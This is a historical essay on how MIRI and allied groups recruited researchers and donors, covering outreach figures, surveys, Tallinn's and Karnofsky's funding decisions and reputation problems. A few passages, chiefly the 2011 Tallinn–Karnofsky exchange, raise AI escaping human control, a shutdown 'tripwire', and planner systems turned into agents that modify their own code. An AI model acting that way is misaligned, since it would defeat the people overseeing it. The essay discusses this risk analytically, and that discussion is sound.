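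Inferential distance could explain the same disappointment even if the listeners were not at fault. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Yudkowsky traced the problem to human evolution. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and shared nearly all their background knowledge. A speaker rarely had to explain more than one new concept, and anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thought people still judge speakers this way. A biologist may satisfy a physicist by defending evolution as the simplest explanation, but someone who has never learned why scientists value simplicity will hear only a weak argument. The evolutionary account is speculative, but Yudkowsky's advice to start from what the audience already accepts and supply every step doesn't depend on it.

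A newcomer to AI risk had to accept at least four unfamiliar claims, so small gains in the chance of accepting each one add up. If listeners have a 70 percent chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others, 24 percent will accept all four. If practice in careful reasoning raises that chance to 90 percent, 66 percent will. Someone who accepts one claim is actually more likely to accept the next, so probably fewer listeners are lost than in this calculation, but the practice should still help.

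Muehlhauser used both explanations without separating them, although they lead to different advice. If futurists reasoned badly, the Institute needed another audience, but if they only lacked the intermediate steps, it could have kept its audience and explained itself better. The novel's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the novel attracted different readers and also taught them some of the steps. Muehlhauser tried several ways of presenting the material at networking events and thought they all failed, but it is hard to teach someone four new ideas in a conversation at such an event.

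### What MIRI could count in 2013

After the cutbacks, MIRI's direct outreach in 2013 consisted of a new website, some talks and small events, two e-books made from older writings, and a few articles and interviews. Muehlhauser published the figures he had, though he gave the talks' audience sizes from memory.

| Direct outreach | People reached | Results by the end of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| New website | 28,613 visitors a month, up from 14,843 at the previous address | Hard to measure |
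| Newsletter | 10,024 subscribers, up from 9,152 in January | Hard to measure |
| Talk at the Effective Altruism Summit | About 50 | Some donations |
| Talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook, Quixey and Heroku | About 145 in all | Contact with existing supporters, but no other known effect |
| Relaunch event and book launch | About 65 and 75, mostly close friends of MIRI | No major press stories |
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, an electronic book | 1,379 purchases | Too early to judge |

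The website's traffic nearly doubled, but the newsletter's readership grew by less than a tenth, so most of the extra visitors apparently didn't sign up for it. Muehlhauser's review of *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about the dangers of AI, had about 8,500 page views in a month and led to at least 20 purchases, or one for every 425 views. Buying a book is still a long way from doing research.

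Muehlhauser thought the Effective Altruism Summit talk succeeded because the audience had already considered where their money would do the most good, and so had fewer steps of reasoning left to follow. The other five talks had produced no specific evidence of value. He had not expected any so soon, but he still counted its absence against them.

That absence means very little because the audiences were so small. Suppose one listener in 200 eventually became a donor or researcher, which would be a good result for an hour's talk. With 145 listeners, there would still be a 48 percent chance of getting nobody. MIRI would have needed many more talks, and several more years, to tell a useless talk from a fairly good one.

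The indirect outreach looked better. MIRI kept paying Yudkowsky while he wrote new chapters of the novel, and it gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. MIRI researcher Carl Shulman did research and career counselling for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Muehlhauser credited this work with measurable effects on the money and attention going to long-term causes, but he gave no measurements. MIRI's staff also wrote introductory posts for Less Wrong, but Muehlhauser found their effects hard to measure.

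His main evidence came from asking people how they had become involved. He usually asked when someone first did something useful for the mission, such as donating or doing research, and traced their involvement back to their first contact with MIRI, its close friends or their work. The Harry Potter novel had become the most common first contact, followed by the Sequences. He planned to distribute more paperbacks in 2014, give Yudkowsky time for more chapters, and reduce direct outreach further.

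### What a recruit costs

The paperback stops in the middle of chapter 17, so anyone who wants to read on has to continue from there on the novel's website. Chapter 17 had far more visitors than the chapters around it, and MIRI guessed that between 100 and 400 people a month were arriving from the paperback. It is hard to believe that the upper figure could last, because 2,500 copies would run out of readers in little more than six months unless people were passing the books around. The lower figure gives 1,200 readers a year, nearly half the number of copies, which is an excellent result for a free book.

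MIRI did not say what the paperbacks cost. If it spent $10 on each, or $25,000 in all, it paid about $21 for each reader who went on to the website. The cost of a useful recruit depends on how many of those 1,200 readers eventually do research or give substantial sums. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) included a similar sum, $28,000, for giving copies of the novel to winners of mathematics olympiads.

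| Readers who become useful | Useful recruits | Cost per recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | About $2,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | About $21,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 | About $210,000 |

At the best of these conversion rates, a recruit costs less than half as much as one of MIRI's $5,000 research workshops. At the worst, MIRI would have done better to spend the money on a researcher's salary. In 2013, MIRI didn't know enough to rule out any of the three rates. Cheaper printing might halve the cost per recruit, but that cost varies a hundredfold depending on which conversion rate is right.

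If half of the recruits would have found the field anyway, the cost per additional recruit doubles. The calculation leaves out the time Yudkowsky spent on the novel instead of mathematics. Outreach competed with research much more for his time than for the money spent on paperbacks.

The olympiad grant reversed the usual order of selection by starting with young people who had already proved their mathematical ability and using the novel to interest them. This could produce a far better conversion rate than leaving copies in a school, since mathematical ability is the rarest requirement for technical work. But prizewinners have many other attractive careers to choose from, and judging such a grant still requires checking years later what they did.

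### How much the tracing can prove

Muehlhauser headed the organisation and informally questioned people who had already become useful to it. He had no comparable way of meeting readers who finished the novel and did nothing, or who disliked it and then avoided the subject. He therefore had good evidence that the novel had brought in some useful people, but no conversion rate to compare with the Summit's.

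The novel may also have led his list because so many people had read it. In the *2012 Survey Results* for Less Wrong, 22.1 percent of respondents had come to the site through the novel, about as many as had been there since the Overcoming Bias days. A route that brings in more than a fifth of a community will be a common first contact among its donors and researchers, even if the people it brings are no more useful than anyone else. To show that the novel's readers were more likely to become useful, Muehlhauser would have had to compare the share of them who did with the share among people who came from other sources.

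Crediting someone's career to their first contact with these ideas can also overlook later influences, as Neel Nanda's career shows. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for recruiting and training at Coefficient Giving, collected his account and others from people in the field for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read the novel at 14 and through it found Less Wrong and effective altruism. He later went to a summer camp, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a careers call with the charity 80,000 Hours. At university he still thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. After graduating he spent a year trying internships in AI safety, then took a job at Anthropic, where a good mentor and a suitable research topic led him to commit to the field.

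Muehlhauser's method would attribute Nanda's entry into the field to the novel, while a method based on the last influence would attribute it to the internships or the mentor. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, also read the novel and Less Wrong at school. But he did not expect very capable AI any time soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he ranked the novel fourth, after his university group, a book on existential risk and a workshop. The novel probably helped bring both men into the field, but only in combination with a great deal of later, more direct outreach.

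Nanda's case also shows how long the effects can take. A 14-year-old who reads a novel will not do research for years, so a review written soon afterwards would miss the effect. Donations are delayed too. A critic of Less Wrong pointed out that the median donation among its effective altruists was $0. In *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, Gwern found that people who identified as effective altruists gave more than others of the same age and income, and suggested that many gave little because they were young and poor.

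In a companion review of its papers and interviews on strategy, MIRI admitted that it had no quantitative way to tell whether this work was achieving its goals, and that effects on other researchers would typically take several years to appear. Muehlhauser suggested surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence. He was already gathering more data on outreach but expected the data to change his conclusions only slightly, which was rather confident given how little evidence he had.

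### Did outreach have to come first?

A year earlier, Muehlhauser had given a better defence of the Institute's outreach. He wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the Institute had spent 12 years mainly on building a movement, through the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes. He argued that this work had been necessary to create a community of supporters and possible researchers. He said the community was now large enough for the Institute to find qualified people to hire, if it could afford them, so it could declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

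On this account, outreach was an early stage of the research. The argument for concentrating on a small team depends on the assumption that more publicity would add little to the team's talent or money. That may have been true in 2013, but only because the earlier publicity had worked. Following the same argument in 2000 would have left the team with almost no members.

Other evidence from the time supports the claim about recruits. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Michael Vassar began building a community in New York in 2006 and 2007, where discussion had previously been mostly online. Shulman and two other early members joined the staff, and others became major supporters or community leaders. Vassar then helped to start a visiting fellows programme in the San Francisco Bay Area, which produced more staff. Muehlhauser thought this street-level movement might be Vassar's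 most important contribution, although Vassar had also built up the Summit. People who met regularly had time to cover an inferential distance that was too great for a single talk.

The December newsletter was also a fundraising appeal, with a matching offer of up to $115,000, so Muehlhauser had a reason to tell donors that the first stage had succeeded. The pool was small. A commenter who was around in 2015 later guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. That might be enough to fill a few posts at a specialist nonprofit, but it was far too few for the large academic field that Karnofsky wanted.

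The pool also suited the Institute's need for people who could work on logic and decision theory. Two of the four participants in the November 2012 workshop, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, had degrees in mathematics. Since then the field has turned to experiments on actual AI systems. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, classifies 67 percent of the field's events from 2005 to 2013 as work on foundations and strategy, but only 6 percent of those from 2024 to 2026. Technical safety work rose to about 60 percent. An organisation that stops recruiting once it has enough of the right people may therefore need different ones a few years later.

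### How later researchers entered the field

Larger surveys avoid some of the problems with Muehlhauser's tracing. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on protecting the long-term future or were interested in doing so. It asked how they had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas. Open Philanthropy reported that the related ideas were most often rationality or the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk, and only occasionally futurism or transhumanism. Half of the respondents had encountered the ideas by about 2015, at a median age of 20.

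This does not prove that the Summits recruited badly. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey deliberately favoured recent entrants, and that most of the influences it recorded probably dated from 2015 to 2018, after the Institute's Summits had ended. Popular futurism still brought in a few people. Some respondents had first read about the subject in a Wait But Why blog post on superintelligence that drew on both Bostrom and Kurzweil.

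Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings were among the strongest influences on the respondents, alongside 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism groups. But respondents reported bad experiences more often with organisations and writings connected to the rationality movement than with others. Rose warned that the survey would miss anyone who had been driven away completely, because Open Philanthropy had invited only people with promising careers. Muehlhauser's preferred kind of outreach therefore had a downside that his tracing could not detect and this survey could detect only partly.

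Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023 of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, including employees of AI companies. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. University groups came first with 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 percent, effective altruism conferences with 12 percent and Yudkowsky's writing with 11 percent. No transhumanist organisation appears among the common answers. Bergal cautioned that some respondents had come through organisations whose influence the survey measured, and that respondents may have thought more readily of projects the foundation funded because the foundation was asking.

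Personal contact also mattered in the wider effective altruism movement. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6 percent of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew. Less Wrong had become a less common starting point. These results fit the earlier experience in New York better than they fit the idea that a brilliant text converts strangers by itself, though student groups still need something to read.

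Direct outreach has become easier since then. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people now doing important work came in through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds that many people already worry about AI, so advocates don't have to start from scratch. The millions of people who use capable AI every day need fewer new ideas before the argument makes sense to them. Muehlhauser's preference for indirect outreach was reasonable for 2013, but it depended on a gap between the argument and what people already understood, and that gap has since shrunk.

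### How many people now work on AI safety

Nobody has an exact count of the field's size. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that it grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, with about 600 doing technical work and 500 doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He estimated the size of each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. Commenters thought he had missed people at the large AI companies, and one suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

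80,000 Hours gives a similar total for 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. It attributes some of the growth to public excitement about AI and much of the rest to deliberate recruiting and training. Its main example is BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that has taught more than 7,000 people about AI safety since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. If BlueDot made each of those people only 10 percentage points more likely to do so, it would deserve credit for almost 100 careers.

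The BlueDot figure looks odd next to McAleese's total. Either most of the field has taken one organisation's courses or, as seems more likely, 80,000 Hours counts many jobs that McAleese left out. The 10 percent is also an assumption, chosen to show that even a small effect would be worthwhile. Recruiting people is 80,000 Hours' business, and Coefficient Giving funds such work, so both have an interest in believing that it succeeds. Even so, BlueDot would need to account for only a few dozen additional careers to have done more than seven people normally could by themselves.

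More recruits do not automatically mean more good research. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate from two training organisations that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with around 300 in other kinds of fellowship. Some jobs in the field attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer needs. The main constraint used to be how many people had heard of the problem, and is now how many are good enough to hire. A campaign that reaches another million people will do little to increase that number unless someone can train the ones who respond.

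Newcomers also have less time to become useful. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one commenter guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year may never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the good these people do comes from helping others understand the situation. Answering a separate question about how soon very capable AI might arrive, a participant reported seeing many newcomers do useful work in less than a year. If the guess about research is right, paperbacks for 14-year-olds are now a poor way to find researchers, but courses for experienced engineers and officials could still be useful.

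## How the ideas reached the people who paid for the research

A wealthy newcomer can help much sooner than one who has to learn to do research. The usual argument is that people fund what they understand, so outreach that widens public understanding should bring in more money. Most of the early money for AI risk research came from a few wealthy people, and there are records of what several of them read and whom they met before they gave.

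### Two early supporters

Peter Thiel, a founder of the payments company PayPal, supported the Singularity Institute before the first Summit. Fight Aging! already called him an adviser and patron in April 2006, and credited Tyler Emerson, the executive director, for his support. Emerson wrote in to correct this, saying that Thiel had become involved partly because the Institute's vision, and especially Yudkowsky's work, impressed him. Emerson's account is fairly believable because he was turning down praise for himself. The Summits therefore cannot have won Thiel over, although he helped to found them and his name probably impressed other investors. He later invested in DeepMind too.

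Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, recalled in an interview at the Effective Altruism Global conference (2018) that Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias had convinced him that an AI able to improve itself could get out of control. He wrote to Yudkowsky offering to help and introduced himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype", according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* He became a major donor. In a fundraising appeal for $125,000, which Kaj shared on Less Wrong, Tallinn explained that no organisation on his side of the planet took the problem as seriously as the one making the appeal, so he was following it "across 10 time zones".

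Tallinn knew that the idea went back to I. J. Good, whose paper had been in libraries since before Tallinn was born, but he learned the argument from a blog. Publishing an idea once is evidently not enough to reach the people who might fund work on it. Somebody also has to restate it clearly where a busy programmer will come across it, and that is a form of outreach.

### What Tallinn thought he was paying for

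On 10 May 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell spoke to Tallinn by phone to find out what the Institute had achieved. Dario Amodei joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn edited the transcript together and added the six weeks of emails that followed (*Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, 2011).

Tallinn said he knew little about the Institute's research. He thought its most important contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Many of the AI developers he talked to had never heard of the problem, and those who had could often trace their knowledge to the Institute. He also valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the ideas. But when Karnofsky asked whether the Institute should raise awareness or develop tools, Tallinn answered that tools were clearly more valuable. One tool he wanted was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

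A major donor praised the Institute for its outreach but wanted to pay for research. A donor needs to hear about a problem only once, and after that wants someone to solve it. Donors who have already been persuaded may therefore undervalue the outreach that persuaded them.

Karnofsky doubted that the team could make useful tools so early, and compared the attempt to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He felt like someone with a terminal disease, for whom an uncertain cure was much better than doing nothing. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that it might be so unlike what they imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off.

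Most of the emails discuss Karnofsky's idea of an AI that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the results of many possible actions and report the best plan, and a person would decide whether to follow it. A greedy owner could still use it to seize power, but research on Friendly AI would do nothing to prevent that. Tallinn answered that anyone could turn the planner into an independent agent by adding a simple program to carry out its plans. He also expected its developers, who are always short of good programmers, to use it to work on its own code.

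Tallinn then restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99 percent confidence that the first general AI would be a planner of this kind, would have no side effects, and would not be used to create a more dangerous kind. If these three conditions are independent and equally likely, each must be about 99.7 percent likely. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10 percent. Karnofsky said the restatement was not exactly his view, and that he thought it more likely that people using narrower AI would make the Institute's work obsolete before a general AI existed.

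Later events supported Tallinn's view of the design. AI companies have built agents that carry out plans themselves, and they use those agents to write software. But in 2011, he and Karnofsky, both well informed, argued patiently for six weeks and neither changed his position. Karnofsky later directed far more money to this research than he could have in 2011, but only after something other than that argument had changed his mind.

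### A book, a conference and Elon Musk

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine more capable than people might escape their control. On 3 August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*).

The following January, Musk attended a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit, organised it with help from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER (2015), Tallinn paid for it. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research into keeping AI beneficial. He justified the gift by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them (Robohub, *Elon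 Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015).

According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his fears about AI crystallised in 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. That conversation may explain why Musk helped to found OpenAI, but his worry began earlier, since he had tweeted about Bostrom's book in 2014.

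MIRI and FHI at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year at the time, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Musk's gift would have funded both for five years. Nearly 300 applicants sent FLI research proposals. It chose 37, including one by a MIRI researcher and three on how an AI could learn what people prefer by watching them. The centres at Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

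Musk had limited his share of this round to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 when it saw that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It considered these the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academics working on AI safety. The programme had weaknesses. The organisers encouraged applicants to ask for less than $100,000, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Deep learning, the approach behind most of today's AI, was under-represented among the winners.

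The chain of influence is fairly clear. Yudkowsky persuaded Tallinn through his blog, Tallinn paid for a conference, and Musk left it with evidence that respected scientists shared his concern. Musk was worried before the conference, so he might have given the money anyway. But without it, he would have had no joint endorsement from researchers to cite, and perhaps no organisation would have been ready to distribute the money.

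### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had known the argument since 2007, when he met Michael Vassar, Carl Shulman and others in their circle. In the comments on his 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that he doubted the Institute because he could not comfortably put its chance of success above any particular threshold. Giving on that basis seemed to him like "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone hands over money because a stranger promises an enormous reward with almost no evidence.

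What Karnofsky learned about the Institute did not improve his opinion of it. According to his notes from interviewing its staff in February 2011, they described, among other activities, Vassar's plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet (Karnofsky 2011). In May 2012 he set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, arguing that the Institute had defended its claims poorly and that its work might even increase the risk (Karnofsky 2012). Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, told him that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing.

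Karnofsky kept returning to the subject partly because GiveWell's readers were interested in the Institute and kept asking about it. Few of them can have been as rich as Thiel, and a history of large donations would not mention them, but together they helped keep Karnofsky's attention on AI risk. He later advised one of the largest foundations in the field. This is the best evidence in these cases that a broad audience can influence funding, although the audience was at most a few thousand people who already cared about effective giving.

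He explains why he changed his mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. For years he had taken the lack of support from AI experts as a sign that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in machine learning and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. Few had a concrete reason for dismissing the risk.

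Then *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message much like MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that the problem was real. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none included his own argument about planners and agents. Reports from Puerto Rico confirmed that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had expertise in this question, so he had learned very little from computer scientists' silence.

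A few months of watching other people respond to the argument did more to persuade Karnofsky than eight years of hearing it. This supports outreach, since a foundation may not fund a cause until it looks respectable. But he mentions only the responses of scientists and public figures, not those of ordinary voters. Publicity could also have discouraged him from giving, because after Musk's gift he wondered whether the cause had attracted so much support that it no longer needed his.

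Open Philanthropy's decisions depended heavily on a few people, as Karnofsky (2016) acknowledged in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*. Changing one person's mind could therefore lead to a lot of funding. Between 2016 and 2020 the foundation recommended five grants to MIRI.

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
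| 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining people for work on AI safety |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support |

These grants total $14,756,250, which agrees with the figure of over $14.7 million in the EA Forum's article on MIRI. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the last grant as only $6,243,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), presumably because another donor supplied the rest. If that is the right figure to count, the total is about $13.3 million.

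Open Philanthropy made the first grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, and kept it small so that it would not look like a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the later increase in funding mainly to a very positive review from one machine learning researcher, whom others in that field considered outstanding. The reviewer admired MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The opinions of most of its technical advisers still left the foundation sceptical. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) and in its account of the 2020 grant that its view of the advantages and drawbacks had hardly changed, and a committee set the amounts.

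MIRI's choice of mathematics over publicity in 2013 eventually brought in money. One good theorem and a favorable review from one qualified reader helped it secure $3.75 million. This supports the case for putting everything into research. But the foundation persuaded by the review had already decided, after the reception of a popular book, that AI risk was worth funding.

### Could anyone have picked out these readers?

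These donors gave without waiting for the public to agree with them. If outreach is meant to raise money, their histories suggest that clear writing, a book by a respected author and a well-chosen conference work better than television appearances and street campaigns. Such writing and conferences also cost far less than a mass movement.

But nobody knew in advance whom to write for. A fundraiser in California could have listed Thiel as a likely donor, but would have had little reason to approach Tallinn, a programmer in Estonia. Tallinn found the Institute because Yudkowsky's posts were free to read. Suppose that one reader in 100,000 will eventually give $10 million. Each reader is then worth $100 on average, but a group of 1,000 readers has a 99 percent chance of containing no such donor. A writer who judged the blog by its first 1,000 readers would therefore almost certainly conclude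 that it raised no money.

This is a good argument for making the ideas easy to find, but a weaker one for trying to convert people who have found them and are not interested, since the rare reader who matters seems to need little persuading. Where persuasion did matter, reputation was important. Tallinn said in 2018 that his career had given him a "brand" he could attach to arguments that people would otherwise not take seriously. Huw Price, the philosopher who founded CSER with him, had heard those arguments many times, but wrote in the *New York Times* that he began to take them seriously because someone known for practical work in software did.

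Like Muehlhauser's tracing of recruits, these histories leave out the rich people who read the same posts and gave nothing. Some of those people may have decided to build advanced AI.

### Donors who invested in AI companies

Even the donors did not always limit their funding to safety research. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Good Ventures, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Amodei, who had questioned Tallinn's bomb comparison in a phone call ten years earlier, led the company.

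In 2018 Tallinn said that he supported nonprofits almost exclusively, because an organisation with two goals has to sacrifice some of one for the other. He has since described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused. His donations grow with his wealth, and the shares should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when the world most needs him to fund safety research.

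Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Another critic argued that early backing from people known for their concern about AI made Anthropic look safer than it was, helped it to compete, and made it harder for the investors to criticise it later. The critic suggested that Tallinn at least publish his concerns about a company before investing in it.

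Tallinn took these objections seriously. He said that the danger of signalling approval had made him hesitate too, and that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He agreed that it is often unclear whether such an investment does more good than harm. But when he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest, it did not seem obviously better to him.

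Tallinn's strongest point is that his money was replaceable. His endorsement was much harder to replace, because an ordinary venture capitalist could not have reassured a worried researcher who was considering a job at the company. Tallinn also believed that the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in the company's early strategy. If he was right, he gave them something they could not easily have got elsewhere, which weakens the claim that his refusal would have made no difference.

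The policy also has a practical problem, which Tallinn admits, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. If AI advances very quickly, his shares may become very valuable before he can sell them to fund grants, so the money could arrive too late in the case where he expects it to be most useful.

### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropists still pay for much of the independent research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given $205 million since January 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024 across all his causes, five times Musk's gift to FLI. Tallinn also made more than $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and pledged at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

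Public opinion had little to do with how much Tallinn had to give in 2024. He had promised at least 20,000 times the lowest price that ether, a cryptocurrency, reached during the year. That price was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million. A fall in ether's price could reduce the minimum even if the public was very worried about AI.

Voters also do not choose who receives the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a process in which Tallinn and a group of recommenders estimate how useful additional money would be to each applicant. However, so many organisations now compete for the fund that Tallinn has begun experimenting with matching pledges, which reward applicants for finding other donors. An organisation that can explain itself to more people may therefore receive more from him as well.

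AI companies pay for safety research mainly by employing the people who do it. The amount they spend is hard to measure because work that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product. Public concern could lead a company to spend more on safety research to protect its reputation, but competition pushes it to spend less.

Governments have also become large funders. LawZero's $200 million from Canada and Germany is about four times what Tallinn gave in 2024. Public concern could most plausibly have influenced government funding, because ministers have to justify their spending to voters, while Tallinn and Moskovitz do not. But Bengio is well known enough that he could have made his case to ministers privately. Nobody can say how much of the $200 million was due to public concern without knowing what ministers would have offered him if voters had been indifferent.

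## Whether the transhumanist association put scientists off

Bengio could get ministers to listen because he was already one of the best-known scientists in his field. The Singularity Institute had no such standing in 2010. Scientists who came across it often met the argument about AI risk alongside immortality, the Singularity and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Some of the Institute's own supporters feared that this was turning able researchers against the whole subject. If so, some outreach was worse than none, because it put off people whom a more credible speaker might have persuaded later.

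### How a dismissal spreads

Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim, so people judge many claims by who makes them. This is usually sensible, since someone who is wrong about what can be checked is more likely to be wrong about the rest. But it does harm when people extend their judgment of a speaker to the whole subject. A physicist who decides that a speaker on AI risk is a crank may give less attention to someone else's careful paper on AI risk. Colleagues who never heard the speaker learn that the topic is embarrassing and avoid it. Because good researchers stay away, the work remains poor, which reinforces the topic's bad reputation.

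Price (2022), a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk, argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that scientists can be put off a subject because taking it seriously would damage their reputations, which he calls a "reputation trap". His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen near room temperature. Most physicists rejected it after 1989, when other laboratories failed to reproduce the first results. Price thinks the field then became so disreputable that later results got no fair hearing, and that anyone who looked at them with an open mind risked being thought a crank too. He proposes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before scientists can safely ignore it.

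Price's cold fusion example also shows why scientists rely on reputation. He bet that two cold fusion ventures would prove genuine, and in 2019 three physicists judging the bet ruled against him. A team funded by Google looked for the claimed excess heat and found none. A physicist who had ignored the subject for thirty years had missed no new source of energy. Some of the sceptics who gave cold fusion less than a 5 percent chance had links to the Silicon Valley rationalist community. That community grew up around Less Wrong and often complained that scientists dismissed AI risk without a hearing. Price offered to introduce these sceptics to people working on cold fusion nearby, but they were not interested.

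### The dispute of 2010

In August 2010, during the Singularity Summit, a graduate student in pure mathematics posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on Less Wrong. The student had met many clever people and thought it would be good to interest them in existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and the student believed that hearing of him had made them less willing to think about such risks.

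The main example was Yudkowsky's statement that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and Marcello Herreshoff would have to recognise another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else who could do that. Readers could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. Even if it did, they could not check, and people are quick to distrust anyone who seems to claim too much status. The student concluded that the Institute was making a catastrophe more likely, and advised donors to withhold money until it required its staff to be more careful.

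The student had already written to Vassar about this and understood him to mean that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. In the post, the student admitted that this might be a misunderstanding and invited Vassar to state his view publicly.

If Vassar did think this, he was wrong about at least one reader. A commenter under the post wrote that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had been convincing about the risks from technology, but that the site kept raising "red flags". The commenter had understood the argument and largely accepted it, but wondered whether to be associated with the site at all after a recent quarrel in which a prominent contributor had left. A scientist with a career to protect may also have good reason to avoid an embarrassing subject, even if it is sound.

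Carl Shulman thought that the Institute had somewhat damaged the cause's reputation but that its overall effect was positive. The student accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and neither offered figures. Suppose the Institute's outreach brought in ten useful people and put off 500 able scientists. It would have done more harm than good if more than one in fifty of those scientists would otherwise have become equally useful. Vassar's reported view implies that the share was close to zero, while the student knew some of these scientists and thought they were a serious loss. There were hardly any jobs in the field in 2010, so few could have joined at once. But some might have joined five or ten years later if the subject had not already struck them as foolish.

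The student soon backed down in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, posted on 1 October, which lists eight mistakes in the original post and its follow-ups. The posts had appeared while the Institute's staff were busy with the Summit, and had included too little praise to balance the criticism. Long discussions with Shulman had also shown the student that some of the criticism rested on "crucial misconceptions" about what the Institute did. The student saw the irony that posts arguing for better public relations had lost the trust of the people they were meant to persuade.

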